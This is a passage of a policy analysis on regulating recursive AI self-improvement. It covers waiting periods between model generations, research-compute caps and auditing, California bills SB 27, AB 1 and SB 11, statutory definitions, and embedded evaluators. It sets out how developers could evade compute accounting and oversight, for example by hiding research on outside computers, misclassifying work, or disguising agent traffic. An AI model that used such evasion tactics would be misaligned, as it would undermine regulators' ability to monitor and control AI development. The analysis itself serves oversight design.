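Faster research shortens t but leaves w unchanged. If t fell almost to zero, the limit would approach 365 / w generations a year, or about 26 for a 14-day wait, six for a 60-day wait and four for a 90-day wait.

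| Days to build a model | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Almost 0 | No limit | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A 60-day wait between model generations reduces the number built in a given period by a quarter if each takes 180 days to build, and by about 90% if each takes a week. The rule therefore becomes stricter as research speeds up, and officials need to check only dates to apply it.

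Suppose Developer A's research becomes three times as fast, cutting the time it needs to build a model from 180 days to 60. Without a wait, A would go from two generations a year to six. With a 60-day wait, it would go from one and a half to three, so the threefold speedup would only double the number of generations. A 14-day wait would have much less effect, because A would still go from 1.9 generations a year to 4.9.

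The weaker criticism, that no duty becomes stricter when research speeds up, would then be false for A. Under a 60-day rule, A would have a new model waiting 91 days a year before the speedup and about 183 days after it. The waiting would increase just as much if A had sped up by buying more chips. But a company that never used its models for research would lose nothing by keeping them out of research, while a limit on capability would still hold it back.

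### What a wait costs

The formula limits the length of a chain in which each model helps build the next, but not the total number of models a company trains, because it can train several at once. Research can also continue during the wait, since staff can keep working with the previous model.

Suppose the previous model makes research 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model would make it three times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does 60 × 2.5 = 150 days' worth of unaided research. With the new model, it would have done the same work in 50 days, so the wait costs it only ten. In general,

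days lost = w × (1 − old factor / new factor).

A 14-day wait would cost the same company a little over two days.

The delay to research approaches the full w days when the new model is far better at research than the old one. This suits a rule meant to prevent runaway self-improvement, because each generation of models would be a large advance. But the rule would hardly slow a company that improved its models in small, frequent steps, even if those steps added up to rapid progress.

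Anthropic's recent record suggests how a waiting period might work. The company has published results for unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. A 60-day wait would have kept the August model out of research until at least the end of September, by which time Anthropic had a stronger one. Some models would never have done research at the frontier. A 14-day wait would have left each model weeks to help with its successor.

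### When the clock starts

The start of the wait is harder to define than its length. Anthropic's rule applies to models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", and Amodei's legal proposal applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. Both require a measure of capability, and different measures can rank the same models differently. Anthropic's August model had a better (lower) pretraining loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but a worse score on the company's index of benchmarks. If Anthropic had finished Opus 5.5 first, the August model would have advanced the frontier by pretraining loss but not by the benchmark index.

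The end of training is also uncertain, because a company may resume training a model months later. Anthropic's 14 days begin "after training", which, read literally, doesn't prevent the company from using a half-trained version for research while training continues. A developer could also give the model real research problems as practice tasks during reinforcement learning and keep the solutions. A law could close this gap by prohibiting research use from the start of training until the wait ends, except for tests whose results the developer doesn't use to build other models.

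Waiting periods are also hard to apply to a model that is trained continuously. If a company updates its model every night and each update restarts a 60-day clock, the company can never use the model for research. If updates don't restart the clock, the company waits once and can then improve the model indefinitely. The law could instead require a new wait each time the model's score has risen by a set amount since the last version that completed one. On Anthropic's index, which recently rose by about 39 points a year, a five-point rise would take about 47 days. At the earlier pace of about 16 points a year, it would take almost four months. The waits would therefore become more frequent as progress sped up, but the law would again depend on a benchmark index and on honest testing.

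A developer could also get some of a new model's benefit through other models. It could train a smaller model on the new one's output and argue that the smaller one doesn't advance the frontier. It could also use a competitor's latest model, if it was on sale. Anthropic's promise covers only its own use, so a rival that bought access could use an Anthropic model for AI research from the day of release. Amodei's legal version would avoid this problem if it applied to every frontier developer's use of any new frontier model, whoever trained it.

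These difficulties are less serious than those of measuring acceleration. To enforce a wait, a regulator has to establish when training ended and whether anyone used the model for capabilities research in the following weeks. Training and use both leave records on the company's computers, and a court can examine those records without estimating how fast research would have gone without AI.

### Is 14 days too short?

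Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, considers Anthropic's promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations, and that no research takes place during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that moment by 84 days, or less than three months. Häggström considers even this optimistic, because the number of generations may be much lower than six.

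He is also generous to Anthropic in assuming that research stops during the wait. If each new model raised the pace of research only from 2.5 to 3 times the unaided rate, six waits would delay research by about 14 days in total. In the runaway case that worries him, each generation would be a larger advance, and the delay would be closer to his 84 days.

The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for the waits Amodei proposes for the law. Häggström criticizes him for being unwilling to adopt these longer waits unless competitors do too. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do, and preferably stop.

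The formula shows a competitive reason for Amodei's reluctance. If two companies each need 60 days to build a model, one that observes a 90-day wait can go through 2.4 generations a year, while a rival that doesn't wait can go through six. This is a strong argument for making the wait a legal duty, because a law would apply to both companies. It is a weaker argument for the 14-day figure. A company with a 14-day wait could still go through 4.9 generations a year, and in practice the wait would hold up fewer of them because staff could keep working with the previous model.

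How long the wait should be also depends on what happens during it. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took 77 days, so a similar investigation would fit into a 90-day wait but not into one of 14 or 60 days. Evaluators who already worked inside a company could test a new model faster, and might finish many standard tests within two weeks. If evaluators found a problem, a fixed wait would be useless without some power to extend it.

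Häggström's objection therefore applies to the length of the wait Anthropic chose and to its decision to limit itself so little. It doesn't show that a wait is a poor legal trigger, and a legislature that agreed with him could choose a larger w.

### Counting research compute

A waiting period restricts which models can do research, while a compute cap restricts how much research a company can do with all its models combined. Before a cap can work, someone has to find out how the company uses its computing power, and Dean and Larsen propose a four-step method for doing this.

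1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including the chip type, the hours used and who ran it. For a research job, the log includes the code and data, any AI agents that the job started, and the agent that started the job, if there was one. For inference, it includes the model and the amount of text.
2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. It uses AI and human reviewers to divide the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and estimates how much of its compute was idle.
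3. The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods and likely errors. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the published figures.

The definition of capabilities work includes experiments with algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, and training more capable models. It also includes projects that help both safety and capability, so a company can't exempt an experiment merely by pointing out a safety benefit.

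Unlike the state laws' compute thresholds, the definition also includes inference that supports this work. The compute that research agents use would therefore count as capabilities research, and the log would link each agent to the experiments it started.

In the example of a company that does nothing to slow its research, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to customers. Classifiers that detect misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also produces text the company later trains on, which brings the capabilities total to 66%. In a second example, where the company has slowed its research, 20% of compute goes to capabilities work and 51% to customers.

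Dean and Larsen argue that the same records could verify a waiting period. A log of which model ran each job would show whether a new model had worked on research before its wait was over. Anthropic has already published figures on how it divides its compute, so a company can produce such totals, although voluntary figures don't need to withstand attempts to cheat.

### Ways around the accounts

Dean and Larsen don't think the four basic steps are reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a company with billions of dollars at stake would have strong reasons to evade them. They single out two loopholes that don't require an outright lie. A company could do some of its research on outside computers that its logs don't cover, or classify capabilities research as something else. They recommend that each disclosure explicitly deny both practices, so that a company hiding either one would have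 to make a false statement. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from their own leaders.

The random sample in step 3 makes misclassification riskier for the company. Suppose a tenth of the compute reported as other research is really capabilities work. The company draws projects in proportion to the compute they use, so the chance that none of the 30 sampled projects is misclassified is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 2% of the compute is misclassified, the chance rises to about 55%. But the company writes the project descriptions itself, so the sample helps only if the auditor can check them against the code.

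A company could also try to disguise research by its own agents as private customer traffic. Some customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations, so an auditor can see how much compute those requests used but can't read them.

Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. If this means 6% of total compute, a developer that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported. That is a substantial error for a company just under a cap, but it is small compared with the difference between 66% and 20%.

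False reports would also need to have consequences. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53. The requirement could later move into financial filings or a law with serious penalties. Chief executives who could be personally liable would have a reason to check the figures themselves before signing.

### Why research can grow under a cap

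A cap on a share limits research only in relation to everything else the company does, because

research compute = share × total compute.

If a company has 100,000 identical chips and uses 66% of them for capabilities research, a 20% cap would cut the number used for that research from 66,000 to 20,000. But once the company owned 330,000 chips, it could legally use 66,000 for research again. If its number of chips doubled every year, this would take about 21 months. If the number grew tenfold in a year, as Safe Superintelligence expects its computing power to do, it would take about six months.

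A company under a research cap would also have to decide what to do with the rest of its chips. A company with many customers could easily sell the capacity. It might even cut its prices to attract more customers, which would raise its total compute and therefore the amount it could use for research. For a laboratory without customers, a 20% cap would leave four out of every five chips idle, doing safety work or rented to other companies.

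Even when total compute stays the same, a cut in the research share doesn't slow research in proportion. In Redwood Research's formula for AI progress, labor has an exponent of 0.55 in the search for better methods. If compute has the remaining 0.45, a cut from 66% to 20% of the chips leaves the search at

(20/66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58

of its former pace, provided the amount of research labor doesn't change. But AI agents also run on the capped chips. If agents did all the research labor and the company had to cut it by the same proportion, the pace would fall to about 0.3. A compute cap therefore becomes more effective as AI takes over research from people, which is an advantage over rules that count only training runs.

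A fixed cap, like a yearly total of research compute, also doesn't change when a company learns more from each experiment. The cap slows the company at any acceleration factor, but the company takes on no new duties as the factor rises. The weaker form of the criticism still holds unless someone lowers the cap as research becomes more efficient.

An absolute limit on research compute would stop the growth that a limit set as a share allows, but it would have the same weakness. It would also treat companies of different sizes alike, so a limit low enough to slow the largest developer might not affect the others.

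### California's SB 27

SB 27, a California bill called the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would combine both rules. Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced it on December 7, 2026, the first day of the legislative session. His office presents the bill as a way to ensure that AI safety keeps pace with innovation, in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. The session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, and legislators may change the text considerably before any vote.

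Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between risk mitigation, research and development, and customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The state has not yet worked out what this would cost, as Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes. Monthly reports would be less frequent than Dean and Larsen's suggestion of one every two weeks, but far more frequent than the yearly framework reviews in current law.

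The limits themselves fall into several groups:

| Limit in the proposal | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|
| Cap on the share of compute for recursive self-improvement | Part of its compute must go to other uses |
| Delay before internal use | It cannot immediately use a new model to help train others |
| Minimum share for risk mitigation | It must spend some compute on safety and security |
| Limits on automated research | The state could restrict the use of AI for AI research |
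| Speed limits and absolute limits on capability | The state could slow or stop advances beyond a certain level |

The last row comes from Mowshowitz, who describes these limits only as a possibility under the bill. None of the published summaries gives a figure for the cap or the delay, and the effect of the limits depends heavily on both. A 60% cap would require only a small adjustment from the company in Dean and Larsen's first example, while a 20% cap would remove more than two-thirds of its research compute.

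#### Whom the proposal covers

Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. Data Governance Signal describes the covered companies as large frontier developers, SB 53's term for its upper tier. The two descriptions are compatible if Becker was estimating how many companies would meet that definition. If the law instead covered the five fastest, the state would have to rank developers by their rate of progress, which would bring back the measurement problem that a cap avoids.

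#### The findings the state must make

News accounts differ on whether the limits would apply from the start. In Focal News' first article, companies face a cap and a delay, and the California Office of Emergency Services reviews and adjusts both every quarter. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a power to intervene that the office could use only after certain regulatory findings, if AI progress was accelerating at a pace that might threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. Data Governance Signal also lists regulatory findings as a condition for state action, along with a review of less burdensome options. Both versions could be partly right if the law set an initial cap and delay and required findings before the office imposed anything further.

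If the limits applied from the start, the proposal would work like the fixed wait and cap described above, except that the state could make corrections each quarter, such as lowering the cap as research became more efficient. At an acceleration factor of 3, the three months between reviews would bring as much progress as nine months at the old pace.

If the limits required findings, acceleration itself would be part of the legal trigger. Such a rule, which none of the enacted state laws has, would directly answer the weaker form of the criticism. The state might find it fairly easy to show that progress was accelerating, because it would not have to prove that a factor had passed 2 or any other number. Showing that the pace threatened security or control would be harder. The monthly reports would provide only part of the evidence, since they show where compute goes but not how much progress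 it produces. The state would also need evidence from evaluators, and a company facing a costly limit would probably challenge both the evidence and the choice of remedy in court.

The requirement to consider less burdensome options protects companies from an excessive response, but meeting it takes time. If the office needed six months to gather evidence and compare alternatives, a company with a factor of 3 would make as much progress before any limit began as it would have made in a year and a half at the old pace. A default wait or cap would at least restrain the company in the meantime.

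### Supporters and critics of the proposal

Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring SB 27. Bonta linked the bill to his lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to act. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White reports that Becker argued at a press conference that competition between companies drives constant acceleration and leaves safety checks behind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, said there that companies neglect basic safety practices because none will risk falling behind. He urged Governor-elect Xavier Becerra to make the bill a priority.

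This argument about competition is also why a waiting period suits a law better than a voluntary promise, but it holds only for companies the law covers. A cap on five laboratories in California would give a sixth, or one abroad, a chance to catch up.

Mowshowitz endorses the proposal and expects it could seriously slow progress. He would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away and that the danger of waiting is greater. He also lists several employees of AI companies among the bill's supporters, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who based his support on what he had heard about it, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will support it. These personal opinions don't commit their employers.

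Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about caps on a fraction of compute. That worry has some basis, because a cap set as a share of compute lets research grow with the company and is much harder on a laboratory with few customers. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock welcomes how far the debate has moved but warns that an enormous amount of work remains.

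Mowshowitz expects opponents to call the proposal regulatory capture, meaning a law that protects the leading companies from competition. He replies that its limits apply only to those companies and would put them at a disadvantage. The reply is convincing as long as smaller companies are exempt. If the legislature later made smaller companies subject to a cap on the share of compute used for research, a startup with no customers would find it far harder to comply than Google.

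In the same session as SB 27, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a stricter bill that would temporarily halt the development of recursive self-improvement technology, according to Focal News. A halt wouldn't require the state to divide a company's compute into shares, but someone would still have to decide which research it prohibited.

### Waits and caps for developers A, B and C

A wait and a compute cap would both affect Developer A. The wait would take up more of its year as its research accelerated. The developer could comply with a cap fairly easily by moving chips from research to customers, which would increase its revenue. The cap would also allow more research as the developer bought more chips, though the state could limit that increase by reviewing the cap every quarter.

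SB 27 would not cover Developer B if the proposal keeps SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, because B has no revenue. This would be a serious gap, since a laboratory that sells nothing can use nearly all its compute for research. If the law did cover B, a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would be extremely strict, because B could use only a fifth of its chips for that work and would have no customers for the rest. B might respond by releasing a product, renting out chips, or labeling more of its work as safety research.

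A waiting period would suit B better, because it doesn't depend on sales, release or company size. But officials would have to know that B had finished a model. A law could require B to report the end of each large training run to the regulator, and evaluators could check the reported date against B's logs.

Developer C would also escape because it still has no revenue, even though the lower compute threshold in AB 1, another California bill, would cover its training runs. Yet a wait would affect companies like C the most. On 50,000 H100 chips, C's runs of 5 × 10^25 operations take about 29 days, so if preparation added little time, a 60-day wait would cut the number of model generations it could train from more than 12 a year to about four. Whether C had to wait at all would depend on whether the law meant the industry's frontier or C's own. If a model had to be better than every other company's,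 C might never trigger the rule. If it only had to be significantly better than C's previous model, the wait would begin each time C made a large advance.

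## Statutory definitions of self-improvement and thresholds set by regulators

Waiting periods and fixed compute caps apply whether or not a company's research has turned into recursive self-improvement. To make stricter duties begin at that point, legislators can define self-improvement in the statute or let an official decide when a developer has reached it. A definition can easily be too broad or too narrow, and an official's decision takes time and invites lawsuits.

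### California's AB 1 and SB 11

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen California's SB 53. Mowshowitz reports that it treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before both internal use and release, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). SB 53 requires only summaries of whatever assessments a company chooses to make. Under AB 1, Developer A would have to consider whether Model 1 might lead to self-improvement before starting to use it in January.

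A duty triggered when AI systems start building their own successors would begin too late. A law can avoid this problem by treating self-improvement as a risk that companies must assess, because a company can foresee it long before it happens. The number of assessments would also rise with the pace of research. If company A went from developing two new models a year to six, it would have to do six assessments a year instead of two, even if it released none of the models.

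AB 1 would also cover all three hypothetical developers. It lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developer B would qualify because it spends $140 million on a single training run. Developer C trains with 5 × 10^25 operations and spends about $350 million a year on compute, so it would also qualify if the state counts that compute as frontier research. A startup could still train a model with 10^25 operations for about $14 million and have only the lighter duties.

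SB 11 would go further than AB 1. Mowshowitz calls it an outright moratorium. It appears to be Senator Jerry McNerney's bill. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on "self-improving artificial intelligence".

SB 11 needs a more precise definition than AB 1, because an overly broad definition would force a company to stop ordinary research under SB 11 but only to write a few unnecessary pages in a risk assessment under AB 1.

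### Testing the definitions on ordinary research

Politicians and journalists describe self-improvement in ways that would cover very different activities. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) calls it "the process by which AI models build future AI models". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". Neither description is statutory language, but a legislature could easily base a definition on either one.

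In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A law could more easily use a test based on configurations, because an inspector can check what a company's agents are allowed to do and who reviews their work. For example, a statute could apply when AI agents choose experiments, judge the results and put changes into a new frontier model, while people review fewer than half of those decisions.

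The table applies the three definitions to common kinds of research. Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix before training, such as how strongly a model adjusts to each error. An automated search might try 200 combinations of these settings on small models overnight and keep the best.

| Activity | "AI models build future AI models" | Successor designed "without human input" | Agents make most research decisions without review |
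|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher uses a coding assistant and checks its work | Arguably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A program searches for the best hyperparameters | Covered if the program counts as an AI model | Not covered | Possibly covered |
| Agents design and run experiments, and researchers choose which results to use | Covered | Not covered | Depends on how many decisions people review |
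| Agents do all the research, and a manager approves the final model in ten minutes | Covered | Arguably not covered | Covered |

The broad definition would cover almost every AI company, since coding assistants now write much of the code behind new models. It might also cover hyperparameter search, which developers used long before chatbots. SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Some search programs arguably fit that definition, because they infer from earlier results which settings to try next.

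The Governor's wording has the opposite problem. Somebody always chooses a goal, pays for the chips and starts the agents, and each of these is a human input. If people still did 5% of the work and AI did the other 95% instantly, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would be 20-fold. Waiting for experiments would reduce that, but the company could still progress many times faster without meeting the definition. It could also keep one employee in the process to avoid meeting it.

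A legislature could close that loophole by requiring "meaningful" human review, but it would have to define the term. An employee who approved 400 changes in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, which is too little to understand a new training method. An inspector could use company records to calculate the average time available per change and how often reviewers reject proposals. A low rejection rate alone would be weak evidence of inadequate review, because the agents may be making good proposals.

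A definition based on unreviewed decisions handles the manager's ten-minute approval well, but it would also cover hyperparameter search, because the search program chooses experiments and judges the results without anyone reviewing each step. The law could exclude searches among options that people have fixed in advance. Companies might then argue that their agents also choose from a fixed list, if the list was long enough.

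Legislators should also be careful with the word "successor". If a company uses one model to improve a second and the second to improve the first, neither has designed its own successor in the ordinary sense, so a statute should cover work on any frontier model, whichever AI system does it. The statute should also specify whether it applies based on what a model can do or on what the company uses it to do. Proving capability requires testing the model, whereas records are enough to prove use, but only after the work has begun.

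These problems are manageable if the definition triggers only an assessment or a report. In a moratorium, a broad definition would prohibit useful and fairly safe work, and a narrow one would be easy to avoid. SB 11 therefore depends much more than AB 1 on getting the wording right.

### The European Commission's discretion

An official can respond to facts that the drafters of a statute didn't foresee. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission designate an individual model as having systemic risk and change the thresholds for all models.

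Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this above 10^25 operations. Below that line, the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
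- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
- the number of registered end users

Autonomy and access to tools are relevant to research agents. Recital 110 of the Act also lists models training other models as a possible systemic risk. The Commission could therefore designate a very efficient model like Developer C's even if C had used fewer than 10^25 operations. But the two criteria based on users wouldn't support designation if nobody outside C had access. C could also argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model it has never placed on the market.

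Designation is a coverage trigger, so it does not address the weaker form of the criticism. Once the Commission designates a model, the provider has the same duties as the provider of any other model with systemic risk. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation if it has new reasons.

The Commission can also amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of legislation that doesn't require a new vote on the whole law. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can then object within three months, a period either can extend to six.

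After only six months, at the rates assumed earlier, a developer with an acceleration factor of 3 would need about a fifth as much compute to reach a given ability. A threshold that was right when the Commission proposed it would therefore be about five times too high when it took effect. The Commission could set the new threshold lower to allow for this, but to do so it would have to predict the pace of research.

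### California's yearly review

California's agencies have less power. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must first consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, companies and the open-source community.

All three definitions determine whom the law covers. The yearly review could therefore recommend a lower compute threshold, which would bring in Developer C, or a spending test, which would bring in B. It doesn't have to consider whether companies the law already covers should do more as their research accelerates.

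The legislature must also act on any recommendation. A California bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, a year after the department's first recommendations are due. Legislators can make an urgent bill effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI regulation, criticizes the law for lacking "updateability". ARI wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard setting on their own and hold companies to the resulting standards. Under a similar approach in California's vetoed *SB 1047*, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Yearly updates would have been faster than waiting for the legislature but would still have lagged behind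 rapid progress.

### The November report on capping self-improvement

Newsom's administration moved back toward official discretion in a report dated November 18, 2026. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's emergency office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The governor says the report recommends mandatory standards, independent testing throughout training and use, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

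The report also recommends transparency about automated AI research and authority to cap self-improvement in its "most dangerous modes". Combining the two is sensible because they can use different definitions. A company could have to report on all research by AI agents, including fairly routine work, while the state could limit only agents that work with little supervision. Officials would then have a record of earlier research when they considered a cap.

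Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and SB 27 implement the report's recommendations and in some places go further. SB 27 contains the proposed caps, and AB 1 would provide most of the evidence. Under AB 1, the emergency office could issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. Companies would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. But faster research is not an incident, so the state would need another way to find out about it.

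### How embedded evaluators could detect acceleration

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and can compare the company's reports with what its staff and agents are doing. Amodei wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" and says that Anthropic has already begun working with some. AB 1 would require large frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state. Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill doesn't list tracking the pace of research among their tasks, but it would fit there if the law treated self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

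An evaluator could begin by recording how the company works now, then look for changes in several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Possible sign of acceleration | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and test scores of internal models | Scores rise faster than before | The company bought more chips |
| Experiment logs | Agents choose and judge a growing share of experiments | The agents run many cheap tests of little value |
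| Review records | People spend less time on each change | The changes have become smaller |
| Internal plans | Managers bring forward the next model | New hardware arrived early |

An evaluator would need to combine several measures to judge whether AI is speeding up research. Suppose that between January and June, the share of Developer A's experiments chosen by its agents rises from 20% to 60%, and the time between new models falls from 90 days to 45. If A's computing power grew by only a tenth, more chips are unlikely to explain the shorter time between models. The evaluator could report in June that AI was probably speeding up research substantially, without calculating exactly how much.

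An embedded evaluator could give an official this warning much sooner than a separate investigation could. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, including time spent learning how the company worked. An embedded evaluator would already know this and could check the same records every month.

The evaluator's independence matters because interpreting much of this evidence requires judgment. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes California's difficulties with conflicts of interest and with auditing technology with so many uses. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

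If the state assigned evaluators, a company couldn't choose a lenient one or drop a critical one. But an evaluator could still become friendly with the staff or hope for a job at the company. The U.S. nuclear regulator limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant, and an AI law could set a similar limit for evaluators, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

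### Fixed rules and official judgment

A fixed rule is more predictable than an official's discretion. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed 10^25 operations, but not whether an official will find its research dangerously fast. Investors may be reluctant to pay for a data center that the state could restrict a year later. Published guidelines would help, but making them strictly binding would remove much of the flexibility that discretion is meant to provide.

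Officials also need expertise to exercise judgment, and governments find that expertise hard to afford. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. Developer B spends $140 million on one training run. A state office would have to compete with AI companies for many of the same specialists. Embedded evaluators could supply some of the technical knowledge, but officials would still need enough themselves to judge the quality of the reports they receive.

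Companies can influence officials, especially those who depend on them for information or hope to work for them later. A governor could also use a discretionary power against a company that had criticized the administration. Fixed rules reduce both dangers once they are in force, but companies can still influence how legislators write them, as SB 53's opponents did with its revenue threshold.

Delay is the strongest argument against relying entirely on an official's decision. An official has to gather evidence, hear from the company and explain the decision, and then the company can sue. In September 2023, the European Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a "gatekeeper" under the EU's competition rules for large online platforms. ByteDance sued in November, and the EU's General Court upheld the designation eight months later, in July 2024. In eight months, a developer with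 an acceleration factor of 3 would make as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace.

The delay mattered less in ByteDance's case because the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the lawsuit. A California judge could decide differently and block a limit on AI research until after a trial. The judge's decision would depend partly on how clearly the statute described the official's power and the findings needed to use it.

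A vague statutory definition can also be challenged in court. American courts can strike down laws that don't give people fair notice of what is illegal, and they are stricter about criminal laws than about business regulation. This could matter for one of California's new bills, which Focal News reports would impose criminal liability on developers whose models escape human control. Criminal penalties for self-improvement would need a much more precise definition than "AI models build future AI models".

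The two approaches work better together. A fixed event, such as a company's first use of a new model for research, could trigger a review without anyone having to prove that AI research had accelerated. An official could then decide whether the company needed stricter limits. The statute would also have to specify what the company may do during the review.

### Precedents from drug and nuclear law

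Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company usually has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory results, manufacturing information and trial plan. This duty begins years before any sale. The company may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency puts the trial on hold, so the FDA can't block it indefinitely by delaying a decision. The agency can also stop a trial later.

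A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Worker Protection Act* (2026), took a similar approach to AI. A new commission would review notices of "AI capability expansions" and could delay them in limited circumstances, according to the state's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report*. The initiative would allow fines of up to 20% of a company's California revenue for certain violations.

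But an AI model is harder to review than a drug. A drug's first dose in a person is a clear event, whereas a model's first use in real research is harder to identify because it may happen during testing. A developer can also retrain its agents every week, while a drug stays the same throughout its trial. Finally, drug law has relatively few rules on how companies discover drugs, and discovery is the stage that matters most when AI does the research.

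Nuclear law makes the company wait for permission. With few exceptions, nobody in the United States may possess plutonium or enriched uranium without a license, even if they never plan to sell it. Security requirements become stricter as the quantity grows. For the most sensitive materials, the strictest level begins at 5,000 grams by the formula

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium).

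Two kilograms of plutonium are therefore enough to reach it.

An AI license could likewise cover possession of a powerful model and apply to a laboratory that sold nothing. The company would bear the burden of delay, so legislators would need to be confident that the danger justified holding up useful research. The comparison with plutonium fails mainly because the risk from AI is harder to measure. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and two kilograms will be about as dangerous next year as they are today. Training compute is also easy to count, but the same 10^25 operations produce a more capable model each year, and nobody has a reliable formula for combining compute, autonomy and human supervision into one measure of risk.
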